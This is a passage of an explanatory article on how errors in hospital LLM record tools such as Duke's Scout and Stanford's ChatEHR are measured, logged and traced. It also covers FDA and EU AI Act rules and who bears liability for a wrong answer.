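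Duke has published stronger evidence for a similar tool, Scout. Gao and colleagues checked by hand all 187 claims in Scout's answers about five patients and judged six unsupported. Two of the six were correct but lacked a proper citation. The others included outdated information that newer notes contradicted. A link would have led the doctor to the genuine but outdated note, not to the newer one.

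Automatic error counts can be too high. A language model had flagged 17 of the 187 claims as unsupported, and the same check found that 11 of these were false alarms. Stanford's hospital uses a related automatic method to count errors in summaries from its own record tool, ChatEHR. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) estimates that each summary contains, on average, 0.73 statements with no support in the record and 1.60 that contradict it. If Stanford's method produces as many false alarms as Duke's did, the true numbers are lower. In its training video, Stanford tells users to verify outputs before relying on them for decisions.

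### What the rules require

Under the US 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that advises health professionals doesn't count as a medical device if it meets four conditions. One is that professionals can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software.

The FDA revised its guidance on these conditions in January 2026. It recommends that developers explain in plain language what the software is for, what patient information it uses, how it reaches its recommendations and what evidence supports them. Software for urgent decisions may not meet the conditions, because a professional may not have time to review its recommendations. The exemption covers only software for professionals, so a tool that gives patients the same advice doesn't qualify.

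The condition concerns what a professional can review and doesn't require anyone to open a source. A link to the old metformin label would let the doctor review the stated basis for the answer, but it wouldn't reveal the error or show whether the model had relied on its memory.

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems work. Developers and the organizations that use the systems must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period. A medical RAG tool can count as high-risk if it is part of a medical device that needs an outside safety assessment, or if it has a listed use such as emergency triage.

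These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

The Act's general logging rule doesn't mention retrieved passages. A developer could log when a doctor used the system without saving the text the model received, and then nobody could trace the metformin answer to the old label. The six-month minimum may also be too short, since many of the retracted trials in Xu and colleagues' study had been in print for much longer. A hospital that kept logs for only six months could have deleted them before anyone knew the source was bad.

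### Who answers for an error that nobody traced

Malpractice and product liability law, not the FDA's guidance or the AI Act, determine who compensates a patient when a system saved the source of an error but nobody looked at it. These laws differ between countries and between US states.

Hospitals tend to assign the checking to the user. At Duke, a clinician who saves a personal instruction for Scout is responsible for validating the output each time. Yeh and colleagues describe an error that an individual user might have missed even after opening the cited note. While testing a discharge summary task in April 2026, clinicians found that the model sometimes misread descriptions of drug doses and added them up incorrectly. The results looked plausible, and only reviewers who knew the conventions of clinical notes could spot the mistake. Duke caught it before the task went into clinical use,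 and then told the system to copy medication information word for word and never calculate doses.

The doctor in the metformin case is in a similar position. A doctor who opens a cited passage can fairly be expected to notice if it is about a different drug. But the old label names the right drug, so the doctor could discover the error only by knowing about the 2016 change or by seeing the label's date, if the passage includes it. The hospital or company that maintains the collection could have found the outdated label once, on behalf of every doctor who used the system, so it is more responsible for this error, even if the law puts the final decision on the doctor.

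A hospital that saves records of answers also has a duty to act on them after someone discovers a mistake. Duke logs each use of a saved task with its response and citations, so it can identify users whom a defect may have affected. A hospital with similar logs could contact every doctor whose answer cited the old metformin label. It needs to assign someone that job before the error occurs, because a doctor who believed the answer has no reason to report it.
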